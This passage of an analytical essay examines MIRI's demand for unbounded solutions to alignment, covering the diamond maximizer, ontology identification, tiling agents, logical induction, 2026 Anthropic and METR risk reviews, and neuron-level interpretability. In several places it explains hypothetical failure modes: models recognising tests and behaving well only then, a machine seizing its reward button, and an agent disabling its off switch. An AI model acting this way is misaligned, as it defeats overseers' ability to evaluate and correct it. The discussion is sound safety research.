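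All of these explanations depend on facts that could change as a system becomes more capable. An ideal procedure would at least describe what people want from the system at any level of ability, which is a good reason to look for one. But people without one may still have some grounds for trusting the system.

### Yudkowsky's bar of 2022

If MIRI's researchers had held the strict condition, Yudkowsky would have been the most likely to insist on it. But he opened his long 2022 list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone by saying he would accept a powerful system that could carry out some decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He added that he no longer cared how anyone achieved this or why the method worked. He did not require a proof of alignment, a perfect match with human values, or certainty that nobody would die.

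That is a much lower bar than the "unusually high level of confidence" that Soares had asked for seven years earlier. It also leaves out the unbounded premise, because someone who doesn't care about the method can't insist that it approximate an ideal procedure. Yudkowsky kept a weak form of the explanation premise, since he still wanted a justified belief beforehand that the system wouldn't kill everyone. A reckless project that happened to turn out well wouldn't have given him that.

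His picture of success was also practical. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, and thought that people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared these ideas to a small change in neural networks. For decades, most networks used a smooth, S-shaped function called a sigmoid, which worked badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually replaced it with a much simpler function that returns positive numbers unchanged and returns zero for everything else. It is a good engineering trick, and people can use it without stating an ideal learning procedure.

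This is compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote in a 2016 email that Soares included with his comments. He described progress on a safe off switch as a sequence in which researchers notice that the problem is open, solve it in unbounded form, and "much later" find a version that works in practice with the machine learning of the day. That is an order for doing research and not a condition for deployment, so someone can expect the unbounded solution to come first and still accept a practical one that arrives without it.

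Yudkowsky's pessimism in 2022 came from the testing premise. He thought a system powerful enough to matter would face dangerous situations unlike any in its training, and that if it failed, people wouldn't survive to learn from the failure. He also thought deploying only weak systems wouldn't solve the problem. A sponge is perfectly safe, he remarked, but building one doesn't stop somebody else from building something dangerous six months later.

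### What deployment decisions rested on in 2026

Companies have not waited for an unbounded solution. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a case that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It covers models that include Mythos 5, and much of the case concerns how Anthropic's own staff use them. These are some of the claims in it:

| Claim | Kind of support |
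|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide | limited capability |
| Experience with earlier models makes severe, widespread misalignment unlikely | track record |
| The training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment | training |
| It is unlikely, given the results of an alignment assessment | observed behaviour |
| Safeguards are likely to limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment | monitoring and containment |

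None of the claims is that anyone can specify an ideal procedure that the models approximate. The claims are also openly matters of degree. Anthropic concludes from lines of evidence it rates "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" that severe, widespread misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely".

Combining evidence in this way is legitimate if the lines of evidence can fail separately. Suppose two checks each miss one misaligned model in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if both checks miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognise a test and behave well during it, the second check adds nothing and one in ten still gets through. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

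Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

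The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The review therefore can't settle how safe the models were, but it shows which part of the case two organisations with different interests could both accept.

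They agreed that the system isn't capable enough to do the dangerous thing, which is also why the depth-4 planner is safe. A supporter of the deployment reading can accept this explanation too, because the demand applies only to powerful systems, so these deployments don't refute the argument. They do show that companies release systems without meeting its condition, and that the best available justification depends on the systems not yet being powerful enough for the condition to apply.

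That justification gets harder to support as models improve. To argue from limited capability, evaluators need an upper bound on what a model can do, which they get by finding tasks it fails. If a model passes every task, they learn only that it can do at least that much. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 in June, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, and couldn't get one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the model's remaining mistakes, the trend from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

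By November the margin looked smaller. METR had much more access to private data for a separate assessment, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic warns that dangerous capabilities might change suddenly with scale, in which case a measurement from one model would be a poor guide to the next.

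If limited capability stops being a good enough reason to trust a system, another reason has to replace it. In its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute says that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. It also found that several of the properties that make these systems possible to monitor are weakening.

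Better evidence about the models' aims would help, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. METR's November review judged the risk from models dated 15 July to be low, but it came out almost four months after that date.

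## The demand as a test of whether a problem is understood

A researcher can apply the demand to a problem long before there is any system to release. On the clarity reading, anyone who can't state an unbounded solution doesn't yet understand the problem. The test is to write an effective specification of such a solution in pseudocode (ordinary language laid out like a program), leaving no quantity undefined.

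An algorithm's speed doesn't matter for this test. In 2016 a reviewer complained that an algorithm in one of MIRI's papers worked through all possible proofs and so took exponential time. Soares replied that he wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The existing definitions of ideal reasoning couldn't run on any computer, so he read "doubly exponential" mainly as "computable", which he considered progress.

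### The ideal goodness of a chess move

Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who holds that an ideal chess program should play the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and who writes G(*m*) for the goodness of a move *m*. This looks formal and supports theorems, such as that the ideal program never plays a move when one with a higher G is available. But that would be just as true if G(*m*) were the number of letters in the move's name, so the theorem has nothing to do with chess.

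Suppose a programmer tries to build the philosopher's version. They write the code that reads the opponent's moves and draws the board, and use random numbers for G until they have time to write the proper module. When they get to that module, they have no idea what to put in it, because the philosopher's version doesn't give a number for any move. Shannon's full search calculates G(*m*) by scoring finished games and working backward from them.

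Computer scientists usually catch this kind of mistake by insisting on working code. Yudkowsky points out that the programmer in his story got stuck while writing, before running anything, and that the code for drawing the board only delayed the discovery. Someone who knows what being stuck like this feels like can find the mistake faster at a whiteboard. He grants that building something can also help. If Poe had tried to make gears that tell legal moves from illegal ones, and then more gears to choose among the legal moves, he might have hit on the idea of search. Yudkowsky suggests that Shannon had an easier time mainly because Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had by then worked out what computation is. People can therefore fail the test because a tool they need doesn't exist yet.

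Probability theory went through something similar. In his 2015 essay for MIRI, Soares recalls that philosophers and mathematicians kept reasoning themselves into paradoxes for hundreds of years before Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject proper foundations. Joseph Bertrand published a famous one in 1889, about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is chosen at random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. Anyone writing a program to draw a random chord has to choose a method, and would notice that the phrase "a random chord", which sounds definite, leaves that choice open.

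### A machine that makes diamond

Soares's main example has a goal that sounds simple. Programmers must write a program that makes the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. They have a computer the size of Jupiter that runs Python and has access to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories. They don't care what the program takes apart to get the carbon.

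*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses diamond as the goal because physics makes it clear what counts, which avoids some of the difficulty of describing what people value. Yudkowsky's fuller definition on Arbital, which hosted the article, treats any nucleus with six protons as carbon and adds up the time (as defined in relativity) that all such nuclei spend bound to exactly four others. He leaves the definition of "bound" to the reader, which strictly speaking fails the test, but he thinks any exact definition will do if it doesn't give its highest score to something nobody would call diamond. A chemist could supply such a definition, but the diamond machine also has a gap that nobody knew how to fill.

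Soares divides the program's work into modelling the world, predicting what each plan would lead to, and ranking the predicted futures. AIXI can do all three when the goal is reward, because every program it treats as a possible environment has to output the reward as a number. Those programs don't have to output an amount of diamond, so AIXI can't rank futures in the same way when the goal is diamond.

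Suppose the machine watches the world through a camera, and two programs have predicted every picture correctly so far:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Method | tracks every atom and calculates the light reaching the camera | finds patterns in earlier pictures and extends them |
| Predicted pictures | correct | correct |
| Predicted reward | a number in the output | a number in the output |
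| Predicted diamond | somewhere in the program's memory, in an unknown format | nowhere |

The agent can check both programs' predictions without looking inside them, but it has to look inside them to count diamond. Program A's memory represents the atoms as a long string of bits in its own format, and the agent has to consider every possible program. The programmers would need a function that takes any program's memory and returns the number of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, and nobody could write that line of the pseudocode. The function would also fail on program B, whose memory doesn't represent atoms.

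The programmers could avoid the problem by giving a supervisor a button to press whenever the machine does something useful for making diamond. They know where the button's signal enters the model, so they can specify it by hand. But then the machine, like AIXI, may get the most reward by seizing the source of that reward. Soares adds that correct behaviour in a highly intelligent system won't always consist of maximising a signal that a much less intelligent person controls.

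They could also fix the format in advance. Yudkowsky's longer treatment of the puzzle, *Ontology identification*, describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulations of atoms obeying the physics of about 1900. Counting diamond is easy in these simulations, because the program can find the carbon atoms and check their neighbours. But our universe runs on nuclear physics and quantum mechanics, so every straightforward simulation among the hypotheses will eventually predict a wrong picture.

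The remaining hypotheses may be very strange. A gigantic computer built from classical atoms could simulate quantum mechanics and send the correct pictures to the camera, so a hypothesis describing such a computer would fit all the data. An agent that believed this hypothesis would count the carbon atoms in the imaginary computer's parts. It wouldn't count real diamonds, because they would appear in the hypothesis only as data inside the computer.

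An ontology is the set of basic things a model contains, such as atoms or quantum fields. The general problem is to attach a goal to a model when nobody knows what its ontology will be. This problem remains even in the simplified version in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, where the machine has unlimited computing power, can't damage its own processor, and meets no other agents like itself. Soares wanted an algorithm that builds a model with several levels and keeps pursuing diamond as the lowest level changes from atoms to protons and electrons, and then to something else. Humans do something like this when we start with people and rocks, later learn about atoms and what they consist of, and can still identify rocks.

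This explains Soares's two classes of open problem, those that people can already solve by brute force and those they can't. Computer vision was in the first class because the indestructible box supplied a score, and the same is roughly true of every problem whose goal is a reward signal. Soares called the division imperfect. He thought problems already open to brute force mattered a great deal for making AI more capable, but less for keeping very capable systems aligned. Problems can also change class. Chess was beyond even brute force when Poe wrote about it, but by 1950 it lacked only a practical method.

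### Yudkowsky's stages

In the 2016 email that Soares included with his comments, Yudkowsky describes a similar progression for an off switch, from an open problem to an unbounded solution and eventually a practical one. Before that, people only joke that they want AIs to have an off switch but that holding it might be dangerous. He calls the exact problem behind the joke *utility indifference*, which is how to give an agent goals that leave it indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch.

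Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off. It gains up to 10 by disabling the switch. A natural fix is to give it 10 for being switched off, so that it expects the same either way. This proposal is exact enough for someone to find a fault in it. If disconnecting the switch would save electricity worth 0.1 to the agent, the agent will disconnect it, because nothing in its goals gives it a reason to keep the switch working. Nobody could have found a fault like that in the joke. Yudkowsky says that Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference "completely failed to work", but he still counts it as a lot of conceptual progress.

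The unbounded solution is therefore a middle stage, and open problems normally fail the test. Yudkowsky thought the main benefit to the world came earlier, from posing problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. He also expected any technique that ends up in a safe AI to have a very simple core that takes up three paragraphs. When one of MIRI's solutions needed a hard proof, he took that as a sign that its researchers were still "flailing around".

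### Solutions that pass too easily

Some programs pass the test but leave the problem as puzzling as before. MIRI's *tiling agents* problem asks how an agent could build a successor, perhaps a more capable one, and have good reason to believe that the successor will keep the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the answer seems obvious. A programmer could write an agent that simulates each possible successor exactly, works out the consequences of everything it would do, and builds the best one.

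An agent has to be bigger than anything it simulates exactly, including a successor it is deciding whether to approve. If the simulation needs as much memory as the successor has, plus one unit for bookkeeping, an agent with 1,000 units of memory can approve a successor with at most 999, and that successor can approve one with at most 998. Each generation is smaller than the last, which is the opposite of self-improvement. This is easy to miss if the computer is assumed to have unlimited memory. The problem also applies to other things an agent models. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles for agents that are part of the world they act in, includes the requirement that an agent's models fit inside the world they describe.

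Yudkowsky's remedy is to state exactly what the solution simplified away and require a new solution to handle it. In this case, the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. People already do this. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves (otherwise they could have beaten Kasparov themselves), but they had good reason to expect strong ones.

With the new requirement, the next unbounded model is an agent that searches for a formal proof that a proposed successor will act well. A proof can cover many possible actions at once, so the successor no longer has to be smaller. But suppose the successor also acts only on what it can prove. The parent could try to argue that whatever the successor proves is true, so its actions will be safe. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's theorems, rules out this argument, because a consistent logical system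 of the relevant kind can't prove that everything it proves is true.

But it can prove this about a weaker system. One reviewer suggested adding axioms, each of which lets an agent trust the system below its own. Ten added axioms would allow ten generations, but the agents would then lose logical strength instead of memory. Soares answered that nobody at MIRI was planning to run such agents, so the aim wasn't to pick a big enough number. He wanted to use the symptom to find out what was wrong with existing models of reasoning.

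A cruder mistake is to hide the difficulty in a symbol. Suppose someone wants to extend AIXI to a robot that can drop an anvil on its own head, and says the value of an action is *E* + *R*. *E* is the reward AIXI would expect, and *R* is the expected value of everything the action does to the robot's own hardware and reasoning. If *E* is 5 for dropping the anvil and 4 for leaving it alone, the right choice depends on *R*, and nobody has said how to calculate it. *R* has the same fault as the ideal goodness of a chess move, but the fault is harder to spot because the rest of the formula is sound.

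A strict examiner would fail the robot's formula, since *R* is undefined. Simulating the successor is a worse problem for the clarity reading because nothing in it is undefined and it passes. Yudkowsky's warning signs are that the paper was too easy to write and that the problem feels no clearer afterward. Those signs are reasonable, but they rely on the judgement of someone who may still be confused. A pass shows only that the program meets the requirements people have thought of so far.

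### Problems that an unlimited computer creates

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed test that the problem is deep, when it arises only because the computer is assumed to be unlimited. Ann and Bob's coin game was an example, since each player's program had to simulate the other's. Kaj Sotala suspected that the diamond puzzle was another. In the comments on the MIRI essay, he argued that the puzzle comes from thinking of intelligence as something like AIXI, which assumes one true model of the world. AIXI has the computing power to replace its high-level descriptions with one that derives everything from the lowest level. A real system doesn't, so it has to keep several models and use the detailed ones only when the extra precision is worth the extra computation.

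For example, a machine that sorts gemstones with limited resources might test how hard they are and how they bend light, and examine the atoms only when a stone is doubtful. If it later learns about quarks, it adds another model and keeps the old ones. Sotala argued that the question for such a machine is how to connect the right arrangement of subatomic particles in the detailed model to the concept of carbon in the coarser one, and how to make sure that the machine's goal continues to use that concept. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what happens when the one true model turns out not to contain carbon atoms, because the machine uses several models.

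This improves on AIXI-atomic, which relies entirely on a single format. It's a weaker objection to Soares, who had already asked for a model with several levels. Sotala also leaves open how the machine makes the connection. He thought anyone building general AI would have to solve this anyway and that experimental machine learning was the best way to do it, so he expected it to be solved even if nobody was working on safety.

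Cannell suspected that no short answer existed. He described a diamond as a pattern in the mind that depends on a person's model of the world, so the programmers would have to transfer a large part of that model into the machine. If he was right, people may fail to write the pseudocode because it is extremely long rather than because they are confused. The test can allow for that by letting the program learn the long part. Soares counted vision as solvable by brute force on those terms, but the vision program could use the box's scores to check whether it was right, and the diamond machine has no such scores.

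### The programmer from the future

Soares thought AI was still missing tools as important as Judea Pearl's graphical models, which represent uncertain causes and effects as a network. To explain this, he imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its multi-level model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain how to set up the system, what observations to give it, and how it then discovers general relativity. He wasn't sure whether Cannell would expect the same, or would expect the programmer not to know either and to say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

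Cannell replied that the programmer would be using neural networks, many of them like the brain, but would have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing". David Krueger, another commenter on the MIRI essay, was less hopeful. He said researchers understood their learning methods fairly well but not the solutions those methods found, and that the trend was toward more opaque solutions.

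The answer that Soares had raised only as a possibility turned out to be the closest. Today's large language models are big neural networks trained for a long time. They can discuss a diamond as a gem, a lattice of carbon atoms or a quantum system, and explain how the descriptions are related, although nobody wrote an algorithm for multi-level models. Yet at the end of 2025 Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of its research on the inner workings of its models, still included the statement that "nobody really knows how they work internally". So far, Cannell has been right about what people would build but too optimistic about how well they would understand it.

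Supporters of the clarity reading can answer that people who build capable systems they can't explain are confused in exactly the way the test is meant to detect. That answer is mostly right, but supporters who give it must drop Soares's other suggestion, that people who fail the test probably aren't ready to design a practical method, because people who failed it were ready enough to design practical methods for modelling the world.

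A trained network even makes it possible to finish the diamond program:

1. Ask the network to predict what each plan would lead to.
2. Ask it how much diamond each predicted future contains.
3. Carry out the plan with the highest answer.

This has no undefined quantity, but it maximises the network's estimate of the diamond. Suppose the network wildly overestimates the diamond in one future out of every 100,000. Someone who checks a hundred of its estimates will almost certainly find nothing wrong. A search through ten million plans will encounter about a hundred of these mistakes, and it will pick one of them if the false total is higher than any real one. Yudkowsky's remedy applies again, and it now requires a reason to believe that the network's estimates stay accurate for the plans most likely to cause errors.

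### Looking for the concept inside the network

Soares wanted a model in which someone could find the carbon atoms. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, have made some progress toward this with language models. Early studies of individual neurons, each of which computes a single number from its inputs, found some that seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the original network's activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

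That may often be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description in terms of neurons needs no more active parts than one from a sparse autoencoder. About a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model handled subject-verb agreement. In questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of a given city's state, small sets of neurons represented the step from the city to its state, and changing them changed the model's answer.

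In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

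In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata used preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B to estimate how many of its neurons are understood. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% had one main job and only about 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the 2026 result as a working hypothesis, and the exact share of neurons with one main job depends on what counts as one job.

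A network has so many neurons that understanding each one isn't the same as understanding the network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this on 23 open models by counting how many neurons each model needs per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation of a single prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is understood.

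Readable explanations can also be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which haven't learned anything. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that used standard statistics and found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They include some causal methods in this warning, so changing a network and observing the result isn't automatically enough. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

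Still, someone who looked for diamond inside a language model today would probably find something, perhaps a neuron that makes the word "diamond" more likely for gems, playing cards and baseball fields alike. That would be some help, but the machine needs a measure of how much carbon a predicted future contains, and the measure must keep referring to the same substance when the machine's model of physics changes. It must also be accurate for plans unlike anything in the training data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that predicting behaviour in such unfamiliar situations was one of the original aims of interpretability.

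Less ambitious uses are already possible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

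Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for the full understanding of a network's mechanisms that Cannell had predicted. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that over the previous year the team had shifted substantially toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that more of the reasoning in newer models goes unwritten, so people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may miss more of its problems.

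## The demand as a way to choose research problems

Lindsey's team chose its work by how soon it might make AI safer. In his 2015 essay for MIRI, Soares described a very different approach, in which MIRI's researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". One can simplify the challenge by assuming unlimited computing power, or by choosing a simple goal such as making diamond.

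They then kept only the problems that passed three filters:

- *Tractable*: people can do productive mathematical work on the problem now.
- *Uncrowded*: researchers who are making AI more capable are unlikely to solve it along the way.
- *Critical*: nobody could safely leave it to a machine without solving it first.

Soares included the last filter because capable machines may eventually solve many problems for us, but he thought it was hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning. He described the filters as usually uncontroversial, but the question itself was controversial because he claimed that it leads to problems whose solutions will make future AI safer, whatever its design.

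One useless problem or one success can't settle a claim like that, because the claim is about how much the question yields compared with other ways of choosing problems. Suppose one method produces ten problems that take two years each, and two of the solutions are useful. Another produces ten problems that take six months each, and one solution is useful. The first method has the better success rate, but the second gives twice as many useful results per year of work.

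Soares's evidence was mostly a list of past successes, but to estimate how often such theories prove useful, we would also need to count the ones that didn't. In his 2016 comments, he gave a better reason to expect useful results. He suggested that some deep problems may just be a bad fit for the usual methods rather than especially hard, so a small group could make quick progress by looking where others don't.

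### When to stop

Yudkowsky accepts that unbounded analysis is worth doing only when people are confused about something basic. Suppose someone writes a paper about an algorithm that could steer a robotic car across an ideal flat surface if it had a hypercomputer. He thinks it would be fair to reply that robotic cars already run on real code and that nobody is confused about how to write it. Driving was still one of Hutter's hard cases in 2003, so a problem that was once a good choice can later become pointless to study this way.

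This stopping rule requires both working code and an end to the confusion. Large language models work, but nobody fully understands how, so under this rule theorists need not stop studying them.

People will disagree about when to stop because they disagree about how confused we are. Yudkowsky compares this to planning a trip to the Moon. Someone who thinks today's vehicles could get there with one or two adjustments will see no point in calculating how to fire a cannonball around a perfectly spherical Earth. Someone who suspects we don't yet have the mathematics to describe the trip will want to start with that calculation.

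### Two halves of a problem

MIRI's work on *logical uncertainty* is an example of the research this question can lead to. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that a person could work out in principle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for it, because a conclusion must be at least as probable as whatever implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows logically from facts as basic as 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner who is certain of those facts must already be certain about the digit.

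A program allowed unlimited computing time could calculate the digit, but it would be uncertain about the digit until it finished, so a question about unlimited computing power could still lead to this problem. The researchers wanted any program, however slow, that makes sensible guesses about calculations it hasn't finished. Even Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, didn't provide a way to do that.

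MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (April 2016) announced that the institute's researchers had solved two halves of the problem separately. One half was to respect logical relationships between statements, and the other was to learn from how often similar statements are true.

For the first half, earlier methods guaranteed only that a program's probabilities would be consistent in the limit. A program could give 90% to "this calculation outputs 0" and 90% to "this calculation outputs 1", correct itself when the calculation finished, and still meet that standard. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) sets a stricter one. Suppose a fast program lists groups of three statements, and exactly one statement in each group is provably true. The sum of the three probabilities must then approach 1 as the list goes on, even if the proofs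 are extremely long. The paper's algorithm achieves this, although a single round of its calculations may take exponential time or worse.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, worked on the second half. Their program compares several forecasters and learns which to believe, but it has to wait longer and longer to find out who was right. They illustrate the difficulty with coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once before they see it, the second coin ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on. The loss for each prediction is the square of its error, so a forecaster who always says 50% loses 0.25 each time. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses either 0 or 1. Here is what happens if the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads:

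| Coin | Predictions | Result | Loss for "50%" | Loss for the gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | tails | 2.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | tails | 25 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,000 | heads | 250 | 0 |
| Total | 1,111 | | 277.75 | 111 |

The gambler was wrong about three coins out of four but has the lower total loss. To fix this, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor count a prediction only if the forecaster made it after learning the result of the previous one that counted. This leaves one prediction per coin, so the gambler's total loss is now 3 and the other forecaster's is 1. Their algorithm eventually matches any forecaster that makes the best possible predictions, but they could put only very weak limits on how long that takes.

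The simple method for each half did not help with the other, and the two methods seemed hard to reconcile. Soares found neither result particularly compelling by itself, but the conflict between them surprised him and gave the researchers their next problem.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant recalls in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he found the connection in February 2016, two months before MIRI publicly described the combination as an open problem. He realised that a program failing at either half could lose an unlimited amount of money to a gambler who sees its probabilities and bets against them.

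*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a definition. It treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Traders are programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps they take on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

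Suppose the reasoner prices "this program outputs 0" at 60 cents and "this program outputs 1" at 70 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.30. At most one of the statements is true, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 30 cents. Or suppose the reasoner charges 5 cents for each statement of the form "the *n*th digit of π is a 7". A trader can buy one share in each of a thousand such statements for $50 and collect about $100, because roughly one digit in ten is a 7. If the reasoner kept making either mistake, a trader who was careful about how much to bet at once could make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor must stop making both.

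The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the definition. On day *n* it does the following:

1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list that eventually includes every polynomial-time trader.
2. It gives the traders budgets, which limit their losses.
3. It combines them into one firm, in which traders further down the list have smaller shares.
4. It searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

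Such prices always exist because the rules require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. The firm can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so its total gain never exceeds $1. If any trader could make unlimited profits, the firm that includes that trader could too, so no trader can.

Many other guarantees follow from the same definition. A logical inductor's probability for each statement converges, and the limiting probabilities are perfectly consistent. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gives the example of a brilliant mathematician, such as Ramanujan, whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. A logical inductor would learn to give his new conjectures high probabilities long before it could check them.

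A logical inductor also learns to trust its own future beliefs. It assigns a statement a high probability conditional on its later assigning that statement a high probability. This bears on the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses for agents that build successors, because a logical inductor can have well-founded confidence in its later reasoning without proving that reasoning sound.

### What it costs and who has used it

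Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its running time isn't definite, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm goes through traders and prices. The obvious way to check one set of prices for 100 statements is to consider every combination of true and false, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The algorithm also has no method for choosing what is worth thinking about.

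Another limitation of every logical inductor, however efficient, is that no program can calculate how long to wait for a good answer. Suppose a program could give, for any provable statement, a date after which the statement's price would stay above 99 cents, another date for 99.9 cents, and so on. The price of a statement with no proof never settles at $1, so it would eventually be at or below one of these levels after the corresponding date. People could then use the dates to find out whether any given statement has a proof, which no program can do in general.

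MIRI hoped that logical induction would eventually help with alignment. For example, an AI that learns what people want by watching them might see someone make a losing chess move and conclude that the person wanted to lose. With a good model of reasoners who haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know, the AI could recognise the move as a mistake.

Ten years later, the nearest practical use seems to be making language models more consistent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) borrows the idea of traders with limited abilities and has them bet against a model's stated probabilities. If a model gives a claim 70% in one question format and 60% in another, a trader can sell a $1 bet on the claim for 70 cents, buy the same bet for 60, and keep the 10 cents whether or not the claim is true. In tests of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, such traders made guaranteed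 profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

Training a model against the traders cut their profits to about a hundredth of what they had been on contradictory answers about a claim and its negation. But half the runs ended with a model whose answers were consistent and uninformative. For example, a model that gives every claim a probability of 50% never contradicts itself. Dragonevskiy fixed this by also training the model to be well calibrated, and the model did no worse on its tasks. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent, but partly because it was almost certain of most of its answers. The training also did nothing to stop models from making up facts.

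Consistency tests could matter for safety when people have no other way to check an AI's answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) connects the tests with that problem, but they don't depend on logical induction. Researchers were already checking programs for logically inconsistent outputs in the 1990s, and the idea that people with inconsistent beliefs lose money to a clever bettor goes back to the 1930s. Logical induction is impressive as theory, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called the paper on it "major" in *Stuff That's Happened*, but no practical safety method seems to depend on it.

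### Looking in the wrong place

Soares's question can also direct researchers to the "wrong parts of the search space", as Kaj Sotala put it in the comments on the MIRI essay. Cannell's example was that people who think only about unlimited computation never ask how efficiently the brain uses its resources. If the brain is very efficient, the first general AI will probably resemble a brain, and a theory of safe AI will have to cover artificial brains.

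Logical induction partly escapes this objection because it is about reasoners who can't calculate everything. But its limit on computation is extremely loose, and it gives almost no guidance on what to believe after a minute's thought. For example, a trader that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps on day *n* runs in polynomial time, although on day 10 it would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps, Yudkowsky's rough estimate of how many computations the whole universe allows.

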